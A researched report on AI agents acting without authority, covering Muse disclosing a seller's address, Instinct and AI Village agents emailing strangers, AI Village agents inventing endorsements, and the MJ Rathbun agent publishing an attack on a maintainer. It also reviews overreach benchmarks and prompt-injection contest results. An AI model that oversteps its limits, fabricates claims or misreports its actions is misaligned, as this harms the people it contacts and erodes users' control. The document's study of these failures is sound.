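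"Always allow" might authorise Muse to message a buyer, but it doesn't explain why Muse falsely told him that Robb was there. A buyer who has travelled across a city at night and gets that reply will keep waiting or knock. Robb said it was almost as if Muse were teasing the man.

Muse also mishandled a clear instruction. Robb had set a minimum price for another item, and Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press without further comment. Hinting at a lower price weakens the user's position even if no sale follows, because the buyer now has a reason to hold out.

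This case is better supported than most users' complaints. Robb is a named person who gave an interview, and Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong. *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) covered the story on 30 September, within days of the event. Meta's public acknowledgement was about the price, though, and the details of the night visit come from Robb. He reviews gadgets for a living, so he benefits from the attention, but he also partly blamed his own settings, which someone inventing a scandal would be unlikely to do.

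Robb and the buyer made peace. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps but would consider using it again. He pointed out that the visit could have been far worse for someone more vulnerable. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Sataua (2026) treated the case as a question of how much access people should give their agents.

Another dispute about Muse shows how hard it can be to establish what a user agreed to. Grantham-Philips recounts that Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, found Muse monitoring notifications on his Mac, including those from his messages. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the user had to turn on two separate settings for this to happen. Aten said he had granted neither permission. Although this case involved reading notifications, a user and a company would disagree about the settings in the same way if an agent sent an unwanted message.

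### An "innocuous" email from Instinct

Instinct is an invitation-only personal assistant from the American company Spear Street Technology. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* notes that early testers considered it the most capable consumer agent since OpenClaw. It can finish a booking by fetching a one-time code from the user's Gmail.

In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was innocuous, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), but Stanton said the assistant had broken her trust, and she disconnected it from her email. Her reaction makes sense because she had learned that Instinct could write to anyone in her name without telling her, and a later email might do harm.

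This report is credible because it comes first-hand from a named user, but nobody else appears to have confirmed it. Spear Street later said that it took such worries from its first users seriously and had changed the product to block certain actions. Its reply is consistent with Stanton's account, but the company did not confirm the particular email or specify which actions it now blocks.

OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-generated summary, describes several emails, though Stanton reported only one. It classes the case as a hazard on the ground that no harm has occurred. The same database classes Zenity's staged WhatsApp attack as an incident, but not Stanton's email, which, if Stanton is right, was really sent without permission.

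Instinct revised its *Privacy Policy* (2026) on 26 August, five days after the date the AI Incident Database gives for the email. The policy describes an "autonomous personal assistant" that completes tasks for the user, which may include "engaging third parties on your behalf". A careful reader would gather from this that Instinct may contact other people, but not whether it asks the user first, which was Stanton's concern.

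Disconnecting the account should stop further emails, but the assistant could then no longer do tasks that depend on reading the inbox. It may also keep what it has already read. The AI Incident Database links Stanton's case to another from the same month, in which Instinct reportedly summarised a different user's emails after that user had cut off its access.

### One user's claim about the FBI

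On 20 September 2026, the X user Katie Miller shared Reddit screenshots in which an alarmed user said that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI, unprompted, from their connected Gmail account. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reported that the post had more than 8.2 million views and found no independent evidence that ChatGPT had sent the email. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) had covered the claim the day Miller posted the screenshots. Both articles trace back to the same Reddit user, so they don't corroborate each other.

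The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT stating that it had searched the user's Gmail and sent a message. Even if the screenshots are genuine, a model's description of its actions is poor evidence of what it did. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash reported that it had deleted a secret, but the email containing it was still in the mailbox. A copy of the message in the user's Sent folder, OpenAI's record of the tool call, or an acknowledgement from the FBI would be much better evidence.

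Proof that the email was sent would not establish why ChatGPT sent it. The user might have approved a request without reading it, or chosen a setting that let ChatGPT act without asking. An attacker could also have planted an instruction in the inbox that prompted the message. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed any version of the story.

The claim is technically possible, because someone who connects Gmail to ChatGPT normally gives it permission to send emails. That makes the claim worth investigating, but one anonymous user's word is not enough evidence to count the email as an incident.

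The "no more" in the headline refers to a promise ChatGPT supposedly made afterwards. A promise in a chat doesn't change the account's permissions, and a later conversation may have no record of it, so if the story is true, the user has to rely on the settings for protection.

### What "analyse", "solve" and "sell" leave unsaid

The engineer at Meta asked an agent to analyse a question, nibzard asked one to solve a fault, and Robb asked one to sell a keyboard. None of the three said whether the agent could speak for them while doing the task, though some left more unspecified than others.

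"Analyse" is the clearest of the three, because an analysis is for the person who asked for it and can be completed without publishing anything. The agent may have gone wrong because it found the question on a forum, where people normally answer in the thread. An agent that treats the question as its task, instead of the engineer's request about the question, will tend to reply there too. This is a guess about the cause, but agents confuse an email's contents with their user's wishes in a similar way.

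"Solve" is much more open because it sets no limit on method. A good engineer who was stuck might well have contacted Wokwi, but a human employee would also have thought about whose name was on the report, and would probably have left a note asking whether to send it. nibzard writes that agents "optimize for task completion, not your reputational intent." The screenshots on GitHub came about in much the same way.

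When Robb asked Muse to sell his keyboard, he clearly authorised it to send some messages, since it couldn't sell to a stranger without writing to them. But he didn't say which commitments it could make for him. Answering a question about the keyboard's condition commits him to very little, while accepting an offer commits him to a sale, and giving his address to someone who is on the way commits him to a visit. Meta had advertised negotiation as a feature, and people who hire a negotiator commonly keep the final decision for themselves, as Robb apparently assumed he would.

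Veronica Rivera, who teaches at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, told the Associated Press that using an agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list." In these cases, the agents had access and tasks but no guidance on what they could promise other people. People who use a human assistant rely on shared habits to fill that gap. Most assistants would know, without being told, that they should ask before sending a stranger to the house.

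In the Fortune opinion piece *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026) argues that agents need permission rules before they act in someone's name. Robb's experience suggests that having a rule isn't enough, since his "always allow" setting covered both a reply about the keyboard and the disclosure of his address. More people now face a similar choice about their email. In August, the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) drew attention to the setting that lets Claude send Gmail messages without asking, though the OECD knew of no actual incidents.

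Clearer instructions would have helped in some of these cases. "Analyse this and show the answer only to me" would have made it clear that Meta's agent should not share its answer with others. But users can't list every message they don't want sent, and Robb would have had to foresee the problem with his address to forbid it. Agents also break clear rules. Muse had a minimum price but suggested a lower one. The Decoder recounts that in February 2026 Summer Yue, the head of safety in Meta's AI division, described how an OpenClaw agent deleted her emails despite clear instructions not to, and ignored her commands to stop.

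When an instruction doesn't mention sending, an agent could write a draft and ask. This is easy while the user is available, and Meta's engineer could have answered in seconds. nibzard was asleep, so his agent would have had to wait until morning, delaying a bug report by a few hours. Waiting is a bigger problem in a sale, since a buyer who hears nothing overnight may buy someone else's keyboard. Robb tried Muse to avoid that kind of back-and-forth.

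## Spam and a public attack from agents left running

Muse was selling one keyboard to one buyer. Other people give an agent a broad goal, such as doing good or improving scientific software, and leave it running for days. The agent then chooses whom to contact as well as what to write. In the winter of 2025–26, two such projects led to thank-you emails that strangers resented and a public attack on a volunteer programmer.

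### Acts of kindness by email

Sage, an American non-profit, runs AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies pursue goals that the organisers set. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a Google Workspace account, and the agents share a group chat. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked the ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers' own page on the episode, an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

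The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to people they had never dealt with. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to eleven software developers and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 emails. Later recipients included Linux creator Linus Torvalds and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. AI Digest puts the total in the hundreds, though the only running tally on its page is 157 "acts" by Christmas Day. Another model wrote the narrative on that page, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

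emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, from a site for people who work with email, stresses that nobody had told the agents to use email. That is true, but the organisers had given them mailboxes and asked for acts that people outside would confirm, so email was an obvious choice.

The agents soon neglected the required confirmation. They followed their own rule, "Law M", which required them to look for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then check the Sent folder. These checks proved that an email had been sent, but not that the recipient was glad to get it. AI Digest mentions one warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. Very few of the 157 acts should have counted by the organisers' standard.

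One email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the experiment's logs to reconstruct how it was written and sent. Opus found Pike's address in the public record of a code change, then filled in the recipient, subject and body over several short sessions and pressed Send. The email named the model as its sender and carried a notice that the reader was dealing with an AI system. Pike knew that an AI had written to him, and was furious. Willison objected to the model's name on the email because some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

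Two other developers complained to the agents directly. Dan Abramov told them that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." AI Digest times both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, which would mean Opus emailed Pike half an hour after reading them. That time is probably wrong, because according to the logs Opus didn't write to van Rossum until 18:28.

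### Endorsements that a charity never gave

AI Village's agents had already sent worse emails that autumn. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they wanted charities to use it. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, replied twice and declined both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents about the refusal but added that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The agents exaggerated this claim as they repeated it. They wrote in one email that a senior director had tested the tool, and in others that Heifer was deploying it globally. Claude Opus 4.1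 wrote some of these emails while its memory file contained both the refusal and the supposed validation. The agents also promoted a word puzzle, for which Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers.

Tekofsky found no agent that recorded an intention to lie. In the puzzle campaign, most of the agents started making things up after about five to ten emails. A supervisor who approved the first few emails and then stopped checking would have missed the false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate emails and GPT-5 sent seven with invented endorsements, but those numbers are too small to rank the models.

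Willison thinks the errors are irrelevant, because nobody should let agents email strangers without human review. An unwanted thank-you note already wastes a minute of the recipient's time, but the errors add a second harm, because a false endorsement can mislead one charity and misuse another's name.

On 26 December the organisers changed the agents' instructions to forbid emails to anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They soon also forbade GitHub pull requests and comments, because the agents had started preparing those instead. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, conceded that the team should probably have acted when the agents began emailing charities, though he thought the emails hadn't wasted much of anyone's time.

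The agents obeyed the instruction, at least that day. They built a website where people could ask for help, requested approval to launch it, and didn't launch it when no one answered. Willison first thought that the organisers should have disabled the email accounts instead of relying on an instruction. He then realised that an agent free to use a browser could register with another mail service, so it would need the instruction anyway. But a coded limit on the Workspace accounts would have stopped the emails the agents actually sent. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the Village has grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, so it matters a great deal whether agents keep obeying the instruction.

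### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same program as the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, and had its own GitHub account and blog. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) dates the submission to 10 February. The first version replaced a function in 52 places and failed the project's automatic checks almost immediately. The agent then found three places where the change was safe and measured a 36% gain in speed.

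Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. He had written up the task himself and reserved it for human newcomers as an easy way to learn how the project works. The project also had a general rule that, according to HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back*, required a human contact who could take responsibility for each contribution. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the particular machine to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

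On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. It had searched his past contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed gain from him. It argued from this that he was a prejudiced and insecure hypocrite defending "his little fiefdom". It then posted a link to the attack in the closed thread. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log of the episode, lists these steps under "Counterattack" and includes "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet.

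The agent soon apologised, writing that it had "crossed a line" and should have asked for clarification. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the text. The web address dates the apology to 11 February, the same day as the attack, but Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, dates it a day later. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

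Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its post without the rest of the story. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error.

### How far a person directed the attack

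Six days after the attack, the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported on 21 February that the agent would stop all activity and that the operator was deleting its machines.

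The operator had told the agent to blog often and to set its own reminders to answer comments on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", which told it to stop checking with a person before it wrote to people. After the attack drew criticism, the operator wrote only that the agent should "act more professional".

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Between those two denials, the statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the operator meant "did not tell".

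Shambaugh also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to behave obnoxiously. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing firm had appeared, so it is unclear whether the operator or the agent wrote it.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence on each side. The best evidence against a human pretender is that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. Shambaugh places the attack eight hours into that period.

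The record is much weaker evidence that the operator didn't order the attack. A private message telling the agent to write about Shambaugh would have left no trace on GitHub, and the operator's own account of what happened can't be checked. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, 404 Media referred to an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that much of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents, had clearly come from people.

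On this evidence, an agent very probably wrote and posted the attack, and it is likely but unproven that nobody told it to. Shambaugh argues that whether someone instructed the agent matters little to the public, since harassment this easy to produce is a threat either way. It matters much more for deciding who is legally responsible.

### When an email counts as spam

Abramov called the agents' emails spam, but whether they were depends on the definition. Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists that mail services use to reject email, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email. According to emailexpert, that means substantially similar messages sent at scale without verifiable permission. The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 regulates commercial email and doesn't require permission.

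| | Spamhaus | CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Type of email | Any | Mainly email that advertises or promotes a commercial product or service |
| Permission | The recipient must have given it | Not needed, but the sender must honour an opt-out within ten business days |
| Quantity | Bulk | A single email is enough |
| Other requirements | None; honest bulk email is still spam without permission | Accurate sender details and subject line, a label as advertising, a postal address and a way to opt out |
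| Who acts on it | Mail services that use the blocklists | Mainly federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers; ordinary recipients can't sue |

The right-hand column lists settled law. The Act largely doesn't cover the thank-you emails, because a note praising someone's career doesn't advertise anything. The emails about the word puzzle come closer to being covered, though a free game from a non-profit may not be a commercial product. AI Village's agents have also run merchandise stores, and an email promoting those would very probably have to comply. The Act places its duties on whoever initiates a message. An operator whose software sends advertisements is the obvious candidate, but no court appears to have ruled on who initiates a message sent by an AI agent.

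The thank-you emails are a textbook case of spam under Spamhaus's definition, according to emailexpert. The one doubt is whether they were similar enough to count as bulk, since the agents wrote about each recipient's own work. They probably should count, because a model can now vary the wording of a mass mailing without the effort it once took to write separately to hundreds of strangers.

emailexpert also accuses the agents of "simulated engagement", a practice that M3AAWG, an industry group that fights messaging abuse, had recently condemned. That charge seems mistaken. Under Law M the agents looked at their own Sent folders, which faked nothing for the recipient or the mail service.

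### Whether an AI agent can bind its user

In the law of agency, a legal agent is someone who acts for another, called the principal. A company's buyer, for example, can commit the company to a contract. The buyer has actual authority to do whatever the buyer reasonably believes the company wants, based on the company's words or conduct. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the company has said or done, so the buyer's own claim to have authority is not enough. If the company dismisses its buyer but doesn't tell its suppliers, the buyer's next order may still bind the company.

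Under currently settled law, software is not a legal agent. Agency is a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act for the principal and owes duties such as loyalty. A program can't consent, own money or be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways that person didn't expect. Most American states have laws that recognise contracts made by automated systems without human review, so a seller can't cancel a sale merely because software accepted the offer.

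It is much less clear whether a user is bound when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, for example by accepting a price below their minimum. If the agent is only a tool, the acceptance resembles a typing error, which usually binds the person who made it unless the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. A court could also borrow the idea of apparent authority and ask what the user did to make the message believable. Connecting the agent to their account might be enough. A buyer who receives an ordinary acceptance from the seller's account would then have a good case, but a company that receives an unexplained resignation might have to confirm it before relying on it.

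Vogel describes an AI agent that, without authorisation, called a bank to file a complaint, and argues that the meaning of authorisation is still unsettled when software acts.

The attack on Shambaugh involved no contract, but if a human employee had written the post as part of the job, the employer could have been liable even without approving it. That rule covers employees, so a claim against MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have to rest on the operator's own conduct. Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself*, a law firm's analysis that discusses this case, likewise concludes that those responsible for an agent may face legal risk, while the agent itself should not be liable because it is not a legal person. According to Vogel, California now prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Even without that defence, the claimant still has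 to prove the rest of the case.

### Defamation by an operator who never read the post

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a claimant in a US defamation case must prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to someone else, with the required degree of fault, and that the statement harmed their reputation. Nolo's *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and Libel* explains that a private person need only show negligence, while a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. How these rules apply to an AI agent's operator is still disputed.

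Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but no court has ruled on it. Much of it is speculation about his motives, and courts usually protect statements that readers can recognise as opinion. A claim would have to be based on the invented details, and would depend on whether they were damaging as well as false.

The claimant would then have to prove fault. Actual malice would be difficult to show, because someone who never read a post can hardly have known it was false. Negligence looks easier to prove, at least if a court treated Shambaugh as a private person. He could argue that the operator gave an agent a combative personality and a public blog, then told it to answer critics without asking. The operator could reply that the result was unforeseeable. Shambaugh's own description of the attack as the first of its kind would support that defence, though later operators will find it harder to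 use.

The operator's conduct after publication may be easier to challenge in court. The agent reported the criticism, and the operator let it keep running for six more days with the post still online. Under American law, people can be liable for defamatory material if they know it is on property they control and unreasonably fail to remove it. A claimant could try to extend that rule to an agent's blog.

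The best-known American ruling on AI defamation favours the defendant, but it concerned a developer's liability for output in a private chat. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the case. ChatGPT gave a journalist a fabricated allegation about a man named Walters, who sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The court found that a reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor damages. The journalist had seen warnings about errors, had the real document to compare, and decided within about ninety minutes that the allegation was untrue. The people who read MJ Rathbun's post had no such warnings, and many of them believed it.

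Proving harm could still be a serious obstacle. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy thinks a private person who lost a job because of an AI system's false claim would have a strong case, but expects most claimants to struggle to prove causation and damages. Shambaugh answered the attack within a day or so and won a lot of sympathy, which would weaken a claim for compensation.

Section 230, a federal law, would probably protect GitHub, which hosted the blog. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes the law as shielding internet services from liability for the speech of others. The operator would have trouble claiming the same protection, because the post came from the operator's own agent. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that the law does not protect AI-generated content. Bloomberg Government's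 *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* says only that the protection may not apply if a court treats the AI as a company's own product.

A claimant would also have to find the operator. American courts sometimes allow a lawsuit against an unnamed defendant and order a website to hand over account details, but those details may not identify an operator who registered with a disposable email address. Shambaugh found clues to this operator's location but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record.

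## How often agents send or post without authority

In controlled tests, researchers give agents the same tasks in a simulated environment, record what the agents do and compare it with what the user asked for. They can then count unauthorised posts and messages that news reports miss, such as harmless ones that nobody noticed.

### Real failures turned into tests

Zhang and colleagues published a test of this kind, AuthorizationBench, in October 2026. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions and turned each into a task. The cases came from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. They then created 242 more tasks by changing one feature of an existing task, such as its setting, the harm at stake or the pressure on the agent. The 286 tasks cover ten areas, including office work, travel, health care and education.

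The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model did all 286 tasks in three different harnesses, which are the software that runs a model as an agent. In each harness, it did every task once at low and once at high reasoning effort, a setting for how much it works through a problem before acting. This made 6,864 runs in total.

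The simulated services did not block the unauthorised actions, so that the tasks could test whether an agent would hold back when it was able to go ahead. Every task could be completed within the instructions. Another model played the user. It replied only when the agent contacted it, and it was instructed to refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposed.

The earlier example of the programmer's compilation error shows how the scoring works. The user had let the agent consult a forum but not post there. An agent completes this task if it reports the correct fix, which doesn't require posting, and it oversteps if it publishes a reply. The agent did both, so the researchers counted a success and an overreach.

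The overreach rate is the number of runs with at least one unauthorised action, divided by the number of all runs. In symbols:

R = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

N is the number of runs. For each run i, xᵢ is 1 if the agent took at least one of the unauthorised actions listed for that task, and 0 otherwise. A run in which an agent posted five unauthorised replies therefore adds 1 to the total, not 5. Agents took unauthorised actions in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs, so R = 1,315 / 6,864, or 19.2%.

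The formula misses any overreach that the researchers did not list in advance. If the agent had stayed off the forum but emailed the code to a stranger, the run might have counted as clean. A model scored the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them reached the same result about overreach in 97. In one of the other three, the user had asked the agent to send someone the dates of some performances, and the agent added the venues, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person marked the additions as unauthorised, but the scoring model did not.

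### What changed the rate

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 had the highest, 26.6%. Both ran in the same harness at high effort, so the gap reflects a difference between the models. The harness also affected the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

A model's task completion rate was a poor guide to how often it overreached. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, but their overreach rates ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%.

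The overall rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), but the effect differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Choosing a higher effort setting therefore doesn't reliably make an agent more careful about permission.

Many of the tasks put ordinary pressure on the agent, without an attacker. An urgent item might sit next to the one the user had mentioned, or the approved procedure might take more steps than a shortcut. The researchers used 87 pairs of tasks to compare ordinary pressure with planted instructions. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under planted instructions.

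Developers have put a lot of work into training agents against prompt injection, which may explain part of this difference. But the result doesn't show that attackers are less dangerous. The researchers fixed the planted text in advance, whereas an attacker can revise it after each failure. An attacker also chooses the most damaging action, while an agent under ordinary pressure may do something as minor as reacting to a post.

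### Asking the user first

Agents asked the user something before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. This association does not establish that asking prevents overreach, because the researchers did not control which agents asked. Cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less, and tasks that prompt questions may also have clearer limits. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and area, but tasks in the same area can still differ a great deal.

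The timing of the questions also gives reason to doubt that asking prevents overreach. In 313 runs the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, but in 214 of these it made contact only after it had first overstepped, too late to prevent that first overstep. In the other 99 runs the agent asked something beforehand and overstepped anyway. Models that ask more often also don't always overstep less. GLM 5.3 asked in 30% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8.3%, but GLM 5.3 had the higher overreach rate.

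An experiment could settle the question by making agents ask for approval in a random half of the runs. It would also need real users, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulated user had a precise goal and refused whatever it had not authorised, but a busy person may approve a request without reading it.

### Why the everyday rate is unknown

Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them is too strong, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already failed. The 44 original cases also came from public sources in English, so they are failures that somebody thought worth reporting. Ordinary work includes many tasks that give an agent little occasion to exceed its authority.

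Other tests show that results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 tasks, each with an attractive but unauthorised shortcut. The most capable models overstepped their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. The researchers call this a stress test, not an estimate of how common the problem is in ordinary use. The results are also weak evidence about unintended messages, because most of the violations involved collecting too much information. One agent, asked to draft an email, searched a manager's mailbox for background.

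Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, stayed closer to real use. They took 100 public records of people working with coding agents, cut each one off partway and had a model continue it in the role of the user. In one scenario, GitHub rejected the agent's login while a colleague's valid login lay in a nearby file. An agent that used it would submit code under the colleague's name. The three models they tested used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of sessions. In another scenario, one model went beyond its instructions in 94% of sessions.

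The rate therefore depended far more on the situation than on the model. The rate in everyday use would depend on how often users' agents encounter each situation, which none of these researchers measured.

Overreach probably also varies from user to user. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in each combination of model, effort and harness, and 24.3% of these sets of three included at least one overreach. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, the figure would be about 47% (1 − 0.808³). Apparently, an agent that oversteps on a task tends to do so again when the task is repeated. Someone who regularly gives an agent tasks prone to overreach could see it repeatedly while most users see none.

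### Results for messages alone

The 19.2% figure covers forum replies, file deletions, purchases and other unauthorised actions, and Zhang and colleagues give no separate rate for sending or posting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* treats sending and publishing as a separate category, but the study gives no rate either because its agent followed a script.

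The most useful figures come from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, whose email assistant could do little except send email. In their first test, described earlier, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply about half the time when the user had asked only for a summary, and more than 97% of the time when the user had asked for replies. The user's request had an effect, but an assistant that respected it would almost never have replied when asked only for a summary.

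SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, did worse. It sent unrequested replies to 85% of the neutral emails and 88% of those that falsely claimed permission. The researchers suggest that its training may have dealt with the usual form of attacks, or assumed a simpler situation where the assistant never needs to act on an email.

These rates come from a demanding setup in which the assistant had instructions to send directly whenever appropriate, without showing the user a draft or asking first. A commercial assistant with an approval step would have given the user a chance to stop many of these replies.

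A second test used newer models and no attacker. In each of 100 invented scenarios, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email to the assistant and made two requests. The user had authorised one, such as updating an internal tracker, but not the other, which involved writing to the outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2.

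The researchers then had the user add a sentence saying that messages to outsiders needed the user's approval. This prevented most of the unauthorised emails. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%, and the other two models sent none. In many of the real incidents, as in the first version of this test, the user had never said whether the agent could contact other people.

### A contest to hijack agents

An agent that handles a colleague's muddled email well may still fail when someone deliberately attacks it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI.

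The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants, so nobody could knowingly go easy on Anthropic's models.

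An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and then concealed it in its final answer to the user. Concealment matters less for unintended messages, which have already reached their readers even if the agent admits to sending them. The rates are higher when concealment is not required, with Gemini 2.5 Pro taking the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and the most resistant models in 1% to 3%.

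Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound because the rules favoured the attackers. Participants could read the conversation before planting their text and knew which action they were trying to cause. The organisers also switched off the extra filters that some companies put around their models. But the rates average attempts by beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. A skilled attacker in the same conditions would probably succeed more often than the average.

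Newer models have also improved on these results. In the system card describing Claude Mythos 5's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. The competition's figures are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would do on a single attempt.

### What retrying does to a low rate

A success rate of 0.5% means that 199 out of 200 attempts fail, which sounds fairly safe. But an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

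P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the lowest and highest rates in the competition.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.5% | Chance of at least one success at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 91.8% | Nearly 100% |

If each email has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after 8 emails. Against the stronger model, where the rate is 0.5%, the attacker needs 139, which is far more but still not many for someone who can generate emails automatically.

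Real attack attempts aren't fully independent, so the formula can overstate the chance that at least one succeeds. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% within ten. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

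Some setups apparently resist an attack however often someone repeats it, which an average success rate doesn't show. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 but succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. Where attacks did work, repeated attempts produced more successes, and total successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

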